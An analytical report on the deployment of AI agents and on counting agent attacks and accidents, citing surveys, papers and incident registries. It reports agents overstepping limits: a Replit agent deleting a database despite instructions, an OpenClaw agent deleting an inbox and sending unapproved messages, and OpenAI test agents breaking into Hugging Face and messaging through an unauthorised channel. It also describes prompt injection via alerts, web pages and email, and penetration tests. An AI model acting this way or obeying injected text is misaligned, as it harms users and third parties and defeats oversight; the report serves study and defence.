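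Automated tests can miss problems. Among respondents whose firms test agents before release, 61% said that an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure for customers in the past year. This figure doesn't measure how often released features fail, because a firm counts the same whether it released one feature or 1,000.

### Agents in security teams

Security teams can use agents to sort alerts, search for flaws and fix them. Vendors announce many products for this work, but an announcement shows only that a product is for sale. Better evidence would be a named organisation's figures for how many alerts its agents handled, how many they closed without human involvement, and how many of those were real attacks.

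The polls don't show whether agents can dismiss alerts. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 50% of organisations had "security or monitoring agents", a category that could include an agent that checks whether a server is running out of disk space. Dynatrace reports that about half of agent projects in IT operations, cybersecurity and data processing are live or on the way to being live.

That permission matters because attackers can write some of the text in an alert, such as an email's subject line or a file name. They could use that text to tell the agent that the activity is harmless. Someone can reopen a wrongly dismissed alert, but by then the attacker may have had hours to work.

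The evidence is slightly better for agents that search for flaws, because Anthropic's tool calls include security exercises that agents actually carried out, though possibly against practice targets.

Public repositories are the best source of data on the fixes agents make. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) studies security-related work using 33,596 agent pull requests from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars. Codex wrote 65% of these pull requests, so the results mostly describe one product. They also don't cover the patches that companies apply to their own servers.

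### Whose access agents use

An agent needs credentials, such as a password or an API key, to get into other systems. Employees often provide access through OAuth, which lets one service use another on someone's behalf. For example, an employee clicks "allow" to connect an agent to their email, and the email service issues a token that the agent presents with each request. The token may let the agent read every message in the account, even if its job is only to find invoices.

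The best measured data come from Nudge Security, which sells software for monitoring the cloud services that employees use. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) reports that among Nudge Security's customers with at least one agent, the median organisation had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. Agents often worked through the account of the employee who created them, so an agent built by a sales manager could read any customer record that the manager could.

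This also makes it harder to investigate mistakes, because the agent's actions appear in the logs under the employee's name. If the employee moves to another department, the agent may keep its old access. OAuth access lasts until someone revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. In 2025, attackers stole tokens that companies had given to Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts.

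Nudge Security's data come from its own customers, who may use more cloud services than most firms. The company also says that agents "often" use an employee's access, but doesn't give a percentage.

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 31% of organisations let agents work under a person's identity, 43% used shared accounts and 36% gave agents their own identity. Many organisations used more than one method, so these figures don't show how most agents get access. Of 37 companies that enforce permissions for agents, 22 still had agents that shared credentials, according to a VentureBeat report linked in Plumb's article.

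1Password, which sells password management, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026), 71% said their agents could reach sensitive information, and 40% of developers gave agents access that continued after the task ended. In a poll by Delinea, which sells access controls, 42% of IT and security leaders could not automatically remove an agent's access when a session ended. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) adds that enforcement was weakest in build pipelines and in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers.

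Researchers could check these vendors' polls against public code. Robbes and colleagues note that agents' configuration files can list the actions an agent may take without asking. Khosravani and Mockus counted more than 52,000 Claude settings files and versions of them in their April 2026 data. Reading those files would show what developers allow, at least in public projects.

| Task | Best evidence | Scale | Confidence |
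|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code in public projects | Robbes and colleagues; Khosravani and Mockus | 22–29% of 128,018 active projects | High that use is widespread; low for the total amount of code |
| Getting code accepted | *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | 61% of 11,048 closed pull requests in popular projects | Moderate; leaves out direct commits |
| Working inside build pipelines | *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* | About 5,400 Claude workflow files in October 2025 | Moderate that agents are present; low for what they can change |
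| Diagnosing outages | Interviews by Pan and colleagues; *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* | A few documented systems | High that such agents exist; low for how common they are |
| Changing live systems without human review | Plumb | 27% of 140 self-selected respondents | Low |
| Sorting security alerts | Cloud Security Alliance poll, reported by Help Net Security | At most 50% of 228 respondents' organisations | Low |
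| Finding and fixing security flaws | Anthropic's tool calls; *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* | Unknown | Moderate that it happens; low for use inside companies |
| Using an employee's access | Nudge Security's customer data, reported by Help Net Security | "Often"; median of seven agents per organisation that has any | Moderate that it is common; low for the share of agents |

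## Agents that handle money, personal records, public services and machines

Agents that move money, handle medical records or operate machines are harder to count than coding agents, because most of their work leaves no public record. A single error can also cost more than a bad commit. Evidence about these agents comes at four levels:

- A tool exists that would let an agent do the task.
- A company sells or offers a product for the task.
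- An organisation confirms that it uses an agent for the task.
- Someone has measured how many actions agents take.

There is evidence of agent payments at every level, from available tools to measured transactions. Public payment tools exist, and Coinbase has announced a wallet for agents. GoCardless (2026), a British payments company, reports taking a live payment through an agent, and researchers have counted payments on a public blockchain. Even a measured volume can be misleading, because most of the payments in that count turned out to be circular transfers.

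### What financial firms let agents do

Financial regulators have asked more precise questions about autonomy than most consultancies. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey that the bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), an article on a technology news site, gives these results for the 105 firms that completed the full survey:

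| What firms reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Any agents deployed | 80% |
| Agents that support people's decisions | 80% |
| Agents that carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Agents that need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |
| Agents for sensitive activities such as trades, payments or approving customer outcomes, including plans for the next year | At most 9% |

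The 2% is about two of the 105 firms in the sample. The sample wasn't random, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the results describe only the participating firms. Even a random sample of that size with the same result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%.

For security, the 46% matters more than the 2%. Preset rules limit what a hijacked agent can do, but an attacker can cause harm without breaking them. If a rule lets an agent issue any refund under £50, someone who gets 1,000 false claims approved can take almost £50,000. The survey results don't show how strict firms' rules are.

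Counting firms also doesn't show how many agents each one runs. The ten respondents with the most AI systems had 43% of all the systems in the survey and 62% of those that firms considered most important, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). If one of the two firms with broadly autonomous agents is a very large bank, those agents could handle much more than 2% of the activity.

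JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). This doesn't rule out agents that research or recommend trades.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found lower adoption than the British regulators did. Of the 352 financial firms it surveyed worldwide between October 2025 and January 2026, 52% were adopting agents, including 29% that were only piloting them. It is not surprising that this is lower than the regulators' 80%, because the Cambridge survey took place earlier and more than a third of its respondents had 50 or fewer employees.

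The gap on autonomy is much larger. CIO Dive reports a Cloud Security Alliance finding that 62% of financial firms have deployed agents and that 93% of those give them autonomy:

0.62 × 0.93 ≈ 58% of all firms

This is 29 times the British figure for broad autonomy, but fairly close to the 46% of British firms with agents that act within preset rules. The two surveys probably defined "autonomy" differently. For example, an agent that sends a reminder whenever a bill is overdue acts without asking anyone, but few people would call it broadly autonomous.

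The consultancy EY surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders and found that 21% of organisations let agents initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts (*Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings*, 2026). The 21% is more than twice the British ceiling of 9%, even though the 9% includes plans. But EY's survey wasn't limited to finance, and "initiating a transaction" could include ordering office supplies or preparing a payment for a manager to approve. Banks are likely to be stricter about letting agents move customers' money.

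EY also asked about trust. Among the 6% of organisations that can monitor most or all of their agents, detect their errors and recover from them, 54% trust agents to act on financial transactions without prior approval. Among the rest, 33% do. Together these imply:

0.06 × 54% + 0.94 × 33% ≈ 34%

More organisations express this trust than let agents initiate transactions at all, so asking organisations whether they trust agents is a poor way to find out what they permit agents to do.

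Firms may not know exactly what their agents can do. Legal 500 reports that 81% of respondents to the British survey rely on the supplier's assurances and contracts for the most important AI systems they get from outside suppliers. DIGIT reports that 94% have firm-wide AI policies, but only around half say they keep monitoring their systems. These figures cover all kinds of AI, not just agents, but a firm that relies on a supplier's description of an agent will tend to repeat it when a regulator asks.

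### Counting 137 million payments

Bank records are private, but anyone can read the payments on a public blockchain, a shared record of transactions. x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for things online, such as access to data, one request at a time:

1. The agent's software asks a server for something that costs money.
2. The server replies with its payment terms.
3. The software uses the secret key of the agent's digital wallet to sign an authorisation to pay.
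4. A company called a facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted x402 payments made on the Base blockchain in USDC, a digital token that tracks the US dollar. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million between September 17, 2025 and June 23, 2026, an average of about 32 cents each. Others had cited large counts like this as proof that agents now have their own economy.

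To find out how much of the activity was genuine, the researchers traced who had funded the paying wallets and where the recipients sent the money. They grouped wallets that shared an unusual source of funds or had suspiciously similar addresses, then sorted the payments:

| Where the money went | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a completely closed group | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
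| To another wallet in the same group, though some money later left the group | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

One source of funds, for example, supplied 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which took in $415,765 and sent 98.3% of it back to the source. In another case, three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves.

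Inflating the payment count costs little because facilitators pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Some rewards depend on the number of payments, so operators have a reason to inflate it.

Payments within a group aren't necessarily fake. A company that manages wallets for thousands of customers may fund them all from one account, and payments between those wallets may be real purchases. The researchers therefore exclude only the $23.9 million that provably went in circles, so genuine activity was at most $20.3 million. Only $187,861 demonstrably went from outside an identified group to a service in x402's main public catalogue. Over 280 days, these two figures give a range of about $670 to $72,000 a day. By comparison, GoCardless processes over $130 billion a year,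 or more than $350 million a day.

The true number of purchases by agents could be below even the lower figure. Some of the payments counted could be sellers testing their own services from wallets that the researchers failed to connect to them. Ordinary programs can also pay through x402, and the blockchain doesn't record whether a language model chose the purchase. The higher figure is better supported as an upper limit, but it covers only x402 payments on Base. The researchers counted another 49.5 million payments on Solana, another blockchain, using a less precise method.

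Estimates of agent spending also depend heavily on which transfers count as x402 payments. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the request for payment happens outside the blockchain, so an x402 payment looks the same there as any other authorised USDC transfer. That study counts all such transfers and treats the total as an upper limit. Ling and colleagues count only transfers submitted by 30 known facilitators. Without that restriction, their count would rise by less than 3%, but the total value would go from $44 million to $772 million. A few large transfers with no known connection to x402 could therefore make agents appear to spend 17 times as much.

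The catalogue also shows that a product's availability is weak evidence of its use. It listed 25,163 offers payable on Base, but the payments would go to only 811 distinct recipients. Only 234 sellers had received $10 or more through x402.

### Who approves a payment and who can reverse it

An x402 signature proves that someone with access to the wallet's key authorised the transfer but, as with signed web requests, not that the owner wanted the agent to make it. Payments are usually a few cents, but a hijacked agent may be able to spend everything in its wallet. A spending limit enforced outside the model would reduce the possible loss.

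No bank can reverse a blockchain transfer, so a victim usually depends on the recipient to return the money. Stein describes the damage that agents can do with cryptocurrency transfer tools as immediate and irreversible. By contrast, customers can often dispute card payments with the card issuer. Such disputes are more complicated when an agent made the purchase, because the customer authorised the agent but not necessarily that purchase.

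GoCardless took what it calls the UK's first agentic account-to-account payment in September 2026. The payment, a recurring donation to the charity Trussell, went directly between bank accounts without using a card. In October the company added one-off payments. This is confirmed use, although the company has an interest in announcing it and doesn't say how many payments it has taken. If the donor approves only the first collection of a recurring payment, a mistake in the amount can repeat every month until someone notices.

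The regulators treat payments like this as an early development. In July 2026 the FCA's *Mills Review* said consumers would "soon gain" agents that act for them. The FCA's testing programmes have since received applications for several agentic payment pilots, according to Legal 500.

In a YouGov poll of 2,184 British adults for GoCardless in November, only 13% said they were likely to let AI make a payment for them in the next year. In the previous three months, 24% had used an AI assistant to research a product and 7% had bought something because an assistant recommended it. Answers about future behaviour are unreliable, but the poll suggests that agents advise on far more purchases than they pay for.

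The poll also shows that people are unsure who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. If an AI assistant pays the wrong amount or the wrong business, 44% think the company that provides the agent should put it right, while 22% think the payer should be accountable. About 30% said they wouldn't know whether they would get their money back.

Legal 500 reports that in October 2026 four British regulators jointly stated that existing law applies to personal agents and that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibilities of the organisation deploying it. The regulators also told businesses to consider how users authorise an agent's actions and how those users can get redress. The statement makes it harder for a company to blame its software, but doesn't settle who bears the loss when a customer, a shop, a bank and an AI company were all involved.

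Card purchases by agents don't appear on a blockchain, so a count of x402 payments leaves them out. Card companies and merchants are better placed to count them, if they can tell an agent from a person using the same browser.

### Customer and medical records

Estimates of how many organisations use AI to deal with customers range from 16% to 74%, mostly because the questions differ:

| Source | What the figure covers | Result |
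|---|---|---|
| British regulators' survey, from DIGIT | Financial firms with agents for automated customer communications | 16%, or 34% with planned use |
| EY | Organisations that use agents for customer-facing tasks | 60% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Financial firms piloting or using any AI for customer support | 74% |

The Cambridge figure includes chatbots that can only answer questions. EY's "customer-facing tasks" may include drafting a reply for an employee to send. The British figure comes closest to counting agents that communicate with customers directly, though it covers only about 17 firms.

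None of the three figures shows whether the agents can open or change a customer's records. An agent that can change the phone number on a bank account is much more dangerous than one that only gives opening hours and needs no personal data, because an attacker could have the bank's security codes sent to another phone.

Interviews give a clearer idea of what agents do with records. The insurance agent in the study by Pan and colleagues helps clinicians prepare approval requests and get them approved. Pan and colleagues don't describe it as deciding what treatment a patient receives. But a wrong detail in a request could delay treatment, and a request sent to the wrong insurer would irreversibly disclose medical information.

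The interviewed teams generally use agents to assist experts, who check the final output, but a clinician may not read every insurance request. Some agents in the study run in batches, hourly or overnight. Batches can make checking easier, because a person can review the results together before any are sent. If no one reviews them, the same mistake could affect every patient in the batch.

Another interviewed team has an agent that helps sales staff with customer care, so an employee remains between the agent and the customer. But two of the 20 cases involve voice agents that talk at the speed of human conversation, so a supervisor couldn't approve each sentence before the listener heard it. Such agents need strict limits on which records they can open and what they can change during a call.

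Three of the 20 teams use openly released models. Some chose them to save money, and others because regulations prevented them from sharing sensitive data. AI companies' usage logs don't include agents that run on a firm's own computers, so they may especially understate work with confidential records.

### Regulators that use agents themselves

The Bank of England's chief technology officer said in Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* that the bank has 2,000 agents and expects to have 5,000. It has 5,800 employees, so there is already about one agent for every three people. This is confirmed use by a public body, but the count could include both assistants that summarise documents and agents that can change important systems. For security, a single agent with access to payment infrastructure would matter more than hundreds that only help staff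 write memos.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans to use an agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). The FCA receives a billion rows of market data a day and wants the agent to help it find market abuse faster. The article also reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority plans to develop agents that detect harm to consumers. Both projects are planned or in progress, so they aren't yet evidence of deployment.

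Regulators' agents can face an unusual form of prompt injection, because the companies under investigation may write what the agents read. For example, if an agent checks shopping websites for misleading offers, a dishonest shop could hide an instruction on its page to report that everything is in order. This could cause an agent that only lists suspicious sites to miss a case, but if the agent can also close complaints, the attack could erase evidence that consumers had already provided.

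The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also surveyed 130 financial regulators and central banks worldwide, and 31% were piloting or had deployed AI to detect misconduct and monitor markets. That figure includes conventional statistical models, so the share with agents is probably smaller.

Evidence from financial regulators can't show how common agents are in benefits offices, tax authorities or armed forces. An official inventory of government AI could provide better evidence if each entry stated what the agent can read and change, whether an official approves its actions, and how a citizen can appeal. An agent listed only as an "assistant for benefit claims" might summarise letters, recommend a decision or stop someone's payments, and each carries a different risk.

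### Laboratory equipment and drones

Stein gives steering drones as an example of what an action tool can do. This is evidence that such tools exist, but not that anyone relies on an agent to fly a drone. Anthropic's sample offers slightly stronger evidence of use because it includes a cluster of calls about moving reactive chemicals in laboratories, though those calls may have come from tests or simulations.

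Neither source documents an agent operating equipment outside a demonstration. Stronger evidence would include the names of the operator and the machine, the period of use, who could stop the machine, and any safety controls that work independently of the agent. Independent controls matter because a laboratory robot that physically can't open a certain valve is safer than one whose model has only been instructed not to open it.

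| Task | Best evidence | Scale | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making payments or trades at financial firms | Confirmed use or plans: British regulators' survey, from DIGIT | At most 9% of 105 firms | Moderate that it is rare among these firms; low for the whole sector |
| Paying for online services through x402 | Measured volume: Ling and colleagues | $187,861 to $20.3 million in 280 days on Base | High that the headline count exaggerates real use; low for how much agents spent |
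| Making bank payments for consumers | Confirmed use: GoCardless | Live since September 2026; number unknown | Moderate that it happens; low for how often |
| Communicating with customers | Confirmed use: British regulators' survey, from DIGIT | 16% of 105 financial firms | Moderate for these firms; low for access to records |
| Preparing medical insurance requests | Confirmed use: interview by Pan and colleagues | One documented system | High that such agents exist; low for how common they are |
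| Working inside public bodies | Confirmed use: Bank of England, from Technology Record | 2,000 agents at one institution | High that they are in use; low for what they can change |
| Operating laboratory equipment or drones | A tool exists: Stein | Unknown | Low that agents do this outside demonstrations |
| Buying with cards; delivering benefits; defence | Not assessed | Not assessed | No judgement |

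## Counting attacks and accidents

Public counts of incidents involving AI agents range from 44 to 695, mostly because researchers have counted different things. Surveys, logs and lists of tools mainly measure exposure, while incident records are the best public evidence of harm that agents have done. But an incident count alone can't show how likely an agent is to fail, because it leaves out the times when nothing went wrong.

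### What qualifies as an incident

The count of 695 comes from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of failures between agents and the people who use or encounter them. The researchers searched 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, and found 979 that might involve agents. They then removed 29 duplicates and 255 records that met one of their exclusion criteria.

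*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) sets out more detailed rules. (This is a different team from the one that scanned Python MCP servers.) Each record needs a source the researchers could retrieve and a quotation that establishes the event. They set aside 52 leads that lacked this support. The event must also involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority, so deepfakes and most chatbot jailbreaks don't qualify.

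The most useful rule for counting attacks and accidents is to separate real harm from demonstrations. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. A paper on the Copilot flaw has "real-world" in its title, but Kumar and colleagues counted the exploit as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

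The registry has 487 records. Some concern physical machines that don't use generative AI, and in others a person acted on an AI's output or an AI system was the target. In the remaining 336, a generative AI system took the action itself:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack outside research | 56 | 44 |
| Failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
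| Flaw reported by its discoverer or the vendor | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

Of the 336 records, 81 (24%) involve real harm, so counting them all as harmful would overstate the number of harmful incidents about fourfold. The 24% isn't a failure rate, because it depends on which sources are included. One security researcher's website was the first source for 75 of the records, none of which involve real harm, and excluding them raises the share to 31%.

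The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of agent, so the registry doesn't establish that autonomy makes harm more likely. Real harm appears in 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents and 8% of those about assistants, but most of the assistant records are reported flaws and demonstrations. Among attacks and accidents alone, harm occurred in 30 of 33 records for fully autonomous agents and 6 of 7 for assistants.

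One person made or settled the original labels, and a second person, who checked them, could see the first person's answers. The researchers work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest.

### One event, several reports

Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source. To find duplicates, they looked for shared identifiers, sources, quotations or dates, and for similar titles, then reviewed each possible match by hand. They merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Without this step, the total would have been 24% too high.

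A count of reports would include the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, four times. Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026 that an AI agent had compromised its systems. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had done it during a test. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a separate analysis.

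The recorded cause of an incident can also change as more information comes out. Someone who recorded the Hugging Face break-in on July 17 might reasonably have blamed an outside attacker. By July 21, it was clear that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task. A good incident record therefore needs a permanent identifier and a way to correct the details.

Merging reports can hide how far an event spread. During the Hugging Face incident, the models also accessed four accounts on four other services, so that one event affected at least five outside services. Recording events and victims separately avoids both problems.

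### Where the agent was and what caused the harm

An incident record should also show whether the agent was in customer use, internal use or a test, and whether the cause was an outside attacker, a malicious user or the agent's own error. These details matter because an accident in customer use shows a failure of a deployed product, while a break-in during a test may mostly show what a model can do when its developer has relaxed the usual safeguards.

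These details vary widely among the cases below. The Replit case comes from the registry, and METR (2026) disclosed the theft of its own API key. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) cites a press report about the deleted inbox.

| Case | Setting | Cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent, July 2025 | Customer use | Agent's own error | The agent reportedly deleted a live database |
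| OpenClaw user's email, 2026 | Personal use | Agent's own error | The agent deleted the whole inbox, according to its owner, a director at Meta |
| METR's agent dashboard, March 2026 | Internal use | Outside attacker | An attacker stole an API key for publicly available models |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Test | Agents' own actions | Agents broke into servers and obtained private data |

In the METR case, a software flaw had left a control page for a researcher's agents open to the internet, and the attackers got the key through that page. METR believes they didn't access any sensitive data. This was an attack on an agent deployment, but testing whether the model obeys malicious instructions wouldn't have found the weakness.

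### Break-ins during tests

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. According to OpenAI, the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

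The test differed from ordinary customer use. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. It also gave them 898 tasks, 198 of which no earlier OpenAI model had solved. When the agents began exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. OpenAI concludes that a major cause of the break-in was that agents were using very large amounts of computation on apparently impossible tasks.

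The incident is strong evidence that agents can break into real companies and that OpenAI's containment was too weak. It doesn't show how often customers' agents do the same, because customers rarely ask for this kind of work with reduced safeguards. It still belongs in a count of real harm, since Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in the test.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards it uses in production would have detected the incident. The incident can't confirm this, because not all of those safeguards were in use.

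OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert on July 19, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people leading the response to a related problem in July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several warnings.

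OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore can't establish whether similar agent activity in May or June should count as separate incidents.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests and 24 from public documents, and two companies shared the other two anonymously. METR believes most of the 24 public cases occurred during real use.

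Anthropic published 21 of those 24 cases, and OpenAI published the other three. Anthropic may have described more cases in enough detail to include, so the counts don't show that Claude misbehaves seven times as often as OpenAI's models. Treating such a list as a ranking would penalise the companies that disclose the most.

None of the 44 agents effectively disabled its monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that had hidden its actions would be less likely to appear on the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious incidents.

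### Failures that need no attacker

Everyday failures get less attention than break-ins. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) collects 150 incidents from systems with at least two interacting AI or machine-learning components. Of these, 97 came from open-source projects' public reports and 53 from companies' anonymised records. Every incident had a documented cause and either affected users or alerted an on-call engineer.

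| Part of the system that failed | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Retrieving information | 38 |
| Generating output | 31 |
| Using tools | 29 |
| Coordinating steps | 28 |
| Connecting components | 24 |

None of these categories is specifically about attacks. Typical problems include one slow service causing others to fail and a system retrying the same step forever. Not all the systems are agents, but these failures can make an agent unavailable or leave its task half finished.

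Many security tests ignore accidents. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely used test suite, involve an attacker's instructions. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database by mistake. Their registry lists 34 harmful accidents and 44 harmful attacks by generative AI agents, which is reason enough to test for both. These counts depend too much on what people disclose to show which is more common.

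### Prompt injection on live websites

Researchers can count attempted prompt injections on public websites without waiting for a victim to report one. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 suspicious phrases. They also searched two databases of internet-connected machines. They confirmed that 15,387 of the 31,206 matches were instructions intended for AI systems. Most of the rest were things like tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so an unchecked count would have been about twice as high.

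Injections were found on 9,676 pages in the web crawl alone, or about eight in every million, and those pages came from only 285 hosts. A site owner can add the same instruction to thousands of pages, so page counts make the practice look more widespread than host counts do.

The largest group of instructions, with 8,469 instances, tried to make the AI system produce nonsense. Others told systems not to reuse personal information or asked them to reveal that they were bots. Only 157 tried to make the system run commands, such as deleting files or database tables, and 13 sought secrets or hidden system instructions.

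Those 13 attempts were on ten pages. Even if all ten came from the main crawl, the rate would be one page in 120 million. But agents don't visit pages at random, and an attacker would try to place an instruction where a valuable agent was likely to read it. The search could also have missed attacks worded in unfamiliar ways, and it didn't cover private inboxes.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested how well the instructions worked, in 5,200 trials with 13 models that summarised web pages. Smaller models followed up to 8% of the instructions when they received the page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved more of the page's structure. Following an instruction to write nonsense in a summary is very different from sending someone's password to an attacker. The tests were also controlled, and the study didn't count successful attacks on real users.

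Google ran a similar search and had the same problem with educational material, according to its *AI threats in the wild* (2026). Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the company as saying it mostly found website authors who seemed to be running experiments or pranks. A few pages contained instructions for AI assistants to delete all the files on a user's computer, but Google thought this was unlikely to work.

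Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google also found a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. A 32% rise could mean 13 more cases on top of 40, or 3,200 more on top of 10,000. Neither Google nor Forcepoint, a security company that did its own research, found evidence of sophisticated coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint found the same instructions on several domains, which it takes as a sign of organised tools.

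### Prompt injection in email

Email matters more for the assistant described at the start, but there is less evidence about it. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* reports that the most common injections in email try to confuse AI systems that analyse messages for threats. Attacks on agents that manage a mailbox are mostly demonstrations, and the company expects them to remain rare until such agents become common. Darktrace's *How email-delivered prompt injection attacks can target enterprise AI* (2026) reports only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection as of May. Both companies sell email security, so they have little commercial reason to play down the threat.

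A small number of confirmed victims could mean that attacks are rare, that they usually fail or that people don't notice them. If an assistant forwards a password-reset email because of instructions in a stranger's email, an investigator would need the assistant's records to connect the two.

### Problems reported by OpenClaw users

Users sometimes discuss problems that never become official incidents. Akhond and colleagues studied reports about OpenClaw, the personal agent that internet scans have repeatedly found exposed. They screened more than 25,000 posts published on 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026. Two language models both marked 1,218 of these as possibly relevant, and the researchers read those and kept 162. They also kept 180 of the 358 issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's code repository.

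Some posts are first-hand accounts. One user reported that OpenClaw sent Discord and Instagram messages without permission. Another said it got stuck in a loop overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Both incidents could have happened without an attacker, though the posts alone aren't enough to rule one out.

Other posts warn about what might happen or repeat news. One mentions more than 900 exposed installations, but its author may not have found or owned any of them. The 342 posts and issues are therefore evidence of security concerns, but the number of actual incidents among them is unknown.

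Akhond and colleagues assigned 521 weakness labels to these reports. Besides the access problems already mentioned, 18% of the labels concerned exposed information, 17% injection and 12% unsafe execution, such as installing a malicious skill. "Injection" includes ordinary software flaws as well as prompt injection. Each Reddit post received about two labels on average, so the number of labels isn't a count of separate events.

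The researchers also checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none that were relevant. With a sample that small, about 1.5% of the rejected posts could still be relevant. The models filtered out roughly 24,000 posts, so the researchers could have missed up to 360 relevant ones, more than twice the number they found. Many users with problems will also never have posted about them on Reddit.

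### What penetration tests find

In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. This can reveal weaknesses before anyone exploits them. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, by Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM (2026), describes two tests of proprietary agent products in 2025.

One product helps developers fix bugs in their GitHub projects. The testers found that an outsider with permission only to read a project and report bugs could influence the fixes the agent proposed. An outsider could also run commands on the system that hosted the agent and reach stored copies of other projects. The testers used an isolated copy of the product, so they harmed no customers.

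The other product lets users build their own agents. A malicious user could run commands on the underlying system, where the testers found security certificates and details of internal services. Data also remained after a session ended, so one user might have been able to read another's files.

Both products had weak safeguards, but two tests can't show how common such weaknesses are. Even if the two were a random sample, finding serious problems in both would be compatible with as few as 16% of all products having them.

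The tests also help explain why real attacks may go unnoticed. The GitHub assistant's developers treated a user's decision to start the agent as consent to everything it did. This consent offered little protection because an attacker could hide instructions that the agent would read but the user wouldn't see. Existing security monitoring also failed to flag the agent's malicious actions because they came from a trusted internal service. If an attacker had done the same in a live system, the company might have had no incident to report.

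### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

*The CASE Framework* (2026) includes a small collection of 62 documented agent failures. Five date from 2023, nine from 2024, 37 from 2025 and 11 from the first seven months of 2026. The fourfold increase from 2024 to 2025 could have several causes:

reported incidents = agent actions × chance of harm per action × share of harmful events that become public

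If agents took four times as many actions and nothing else changed, the number of reports would quadruple. It would also quadruple if agents took twice as many actions and companies disclosed twice the share of the harm, or if agents took eight times as many actions and each was half as likely to cause harm. In the last case, the count would rise even though individual actions had become safer. More frequent attacks could also raise the count, even if agents were no more vulnerable to them.

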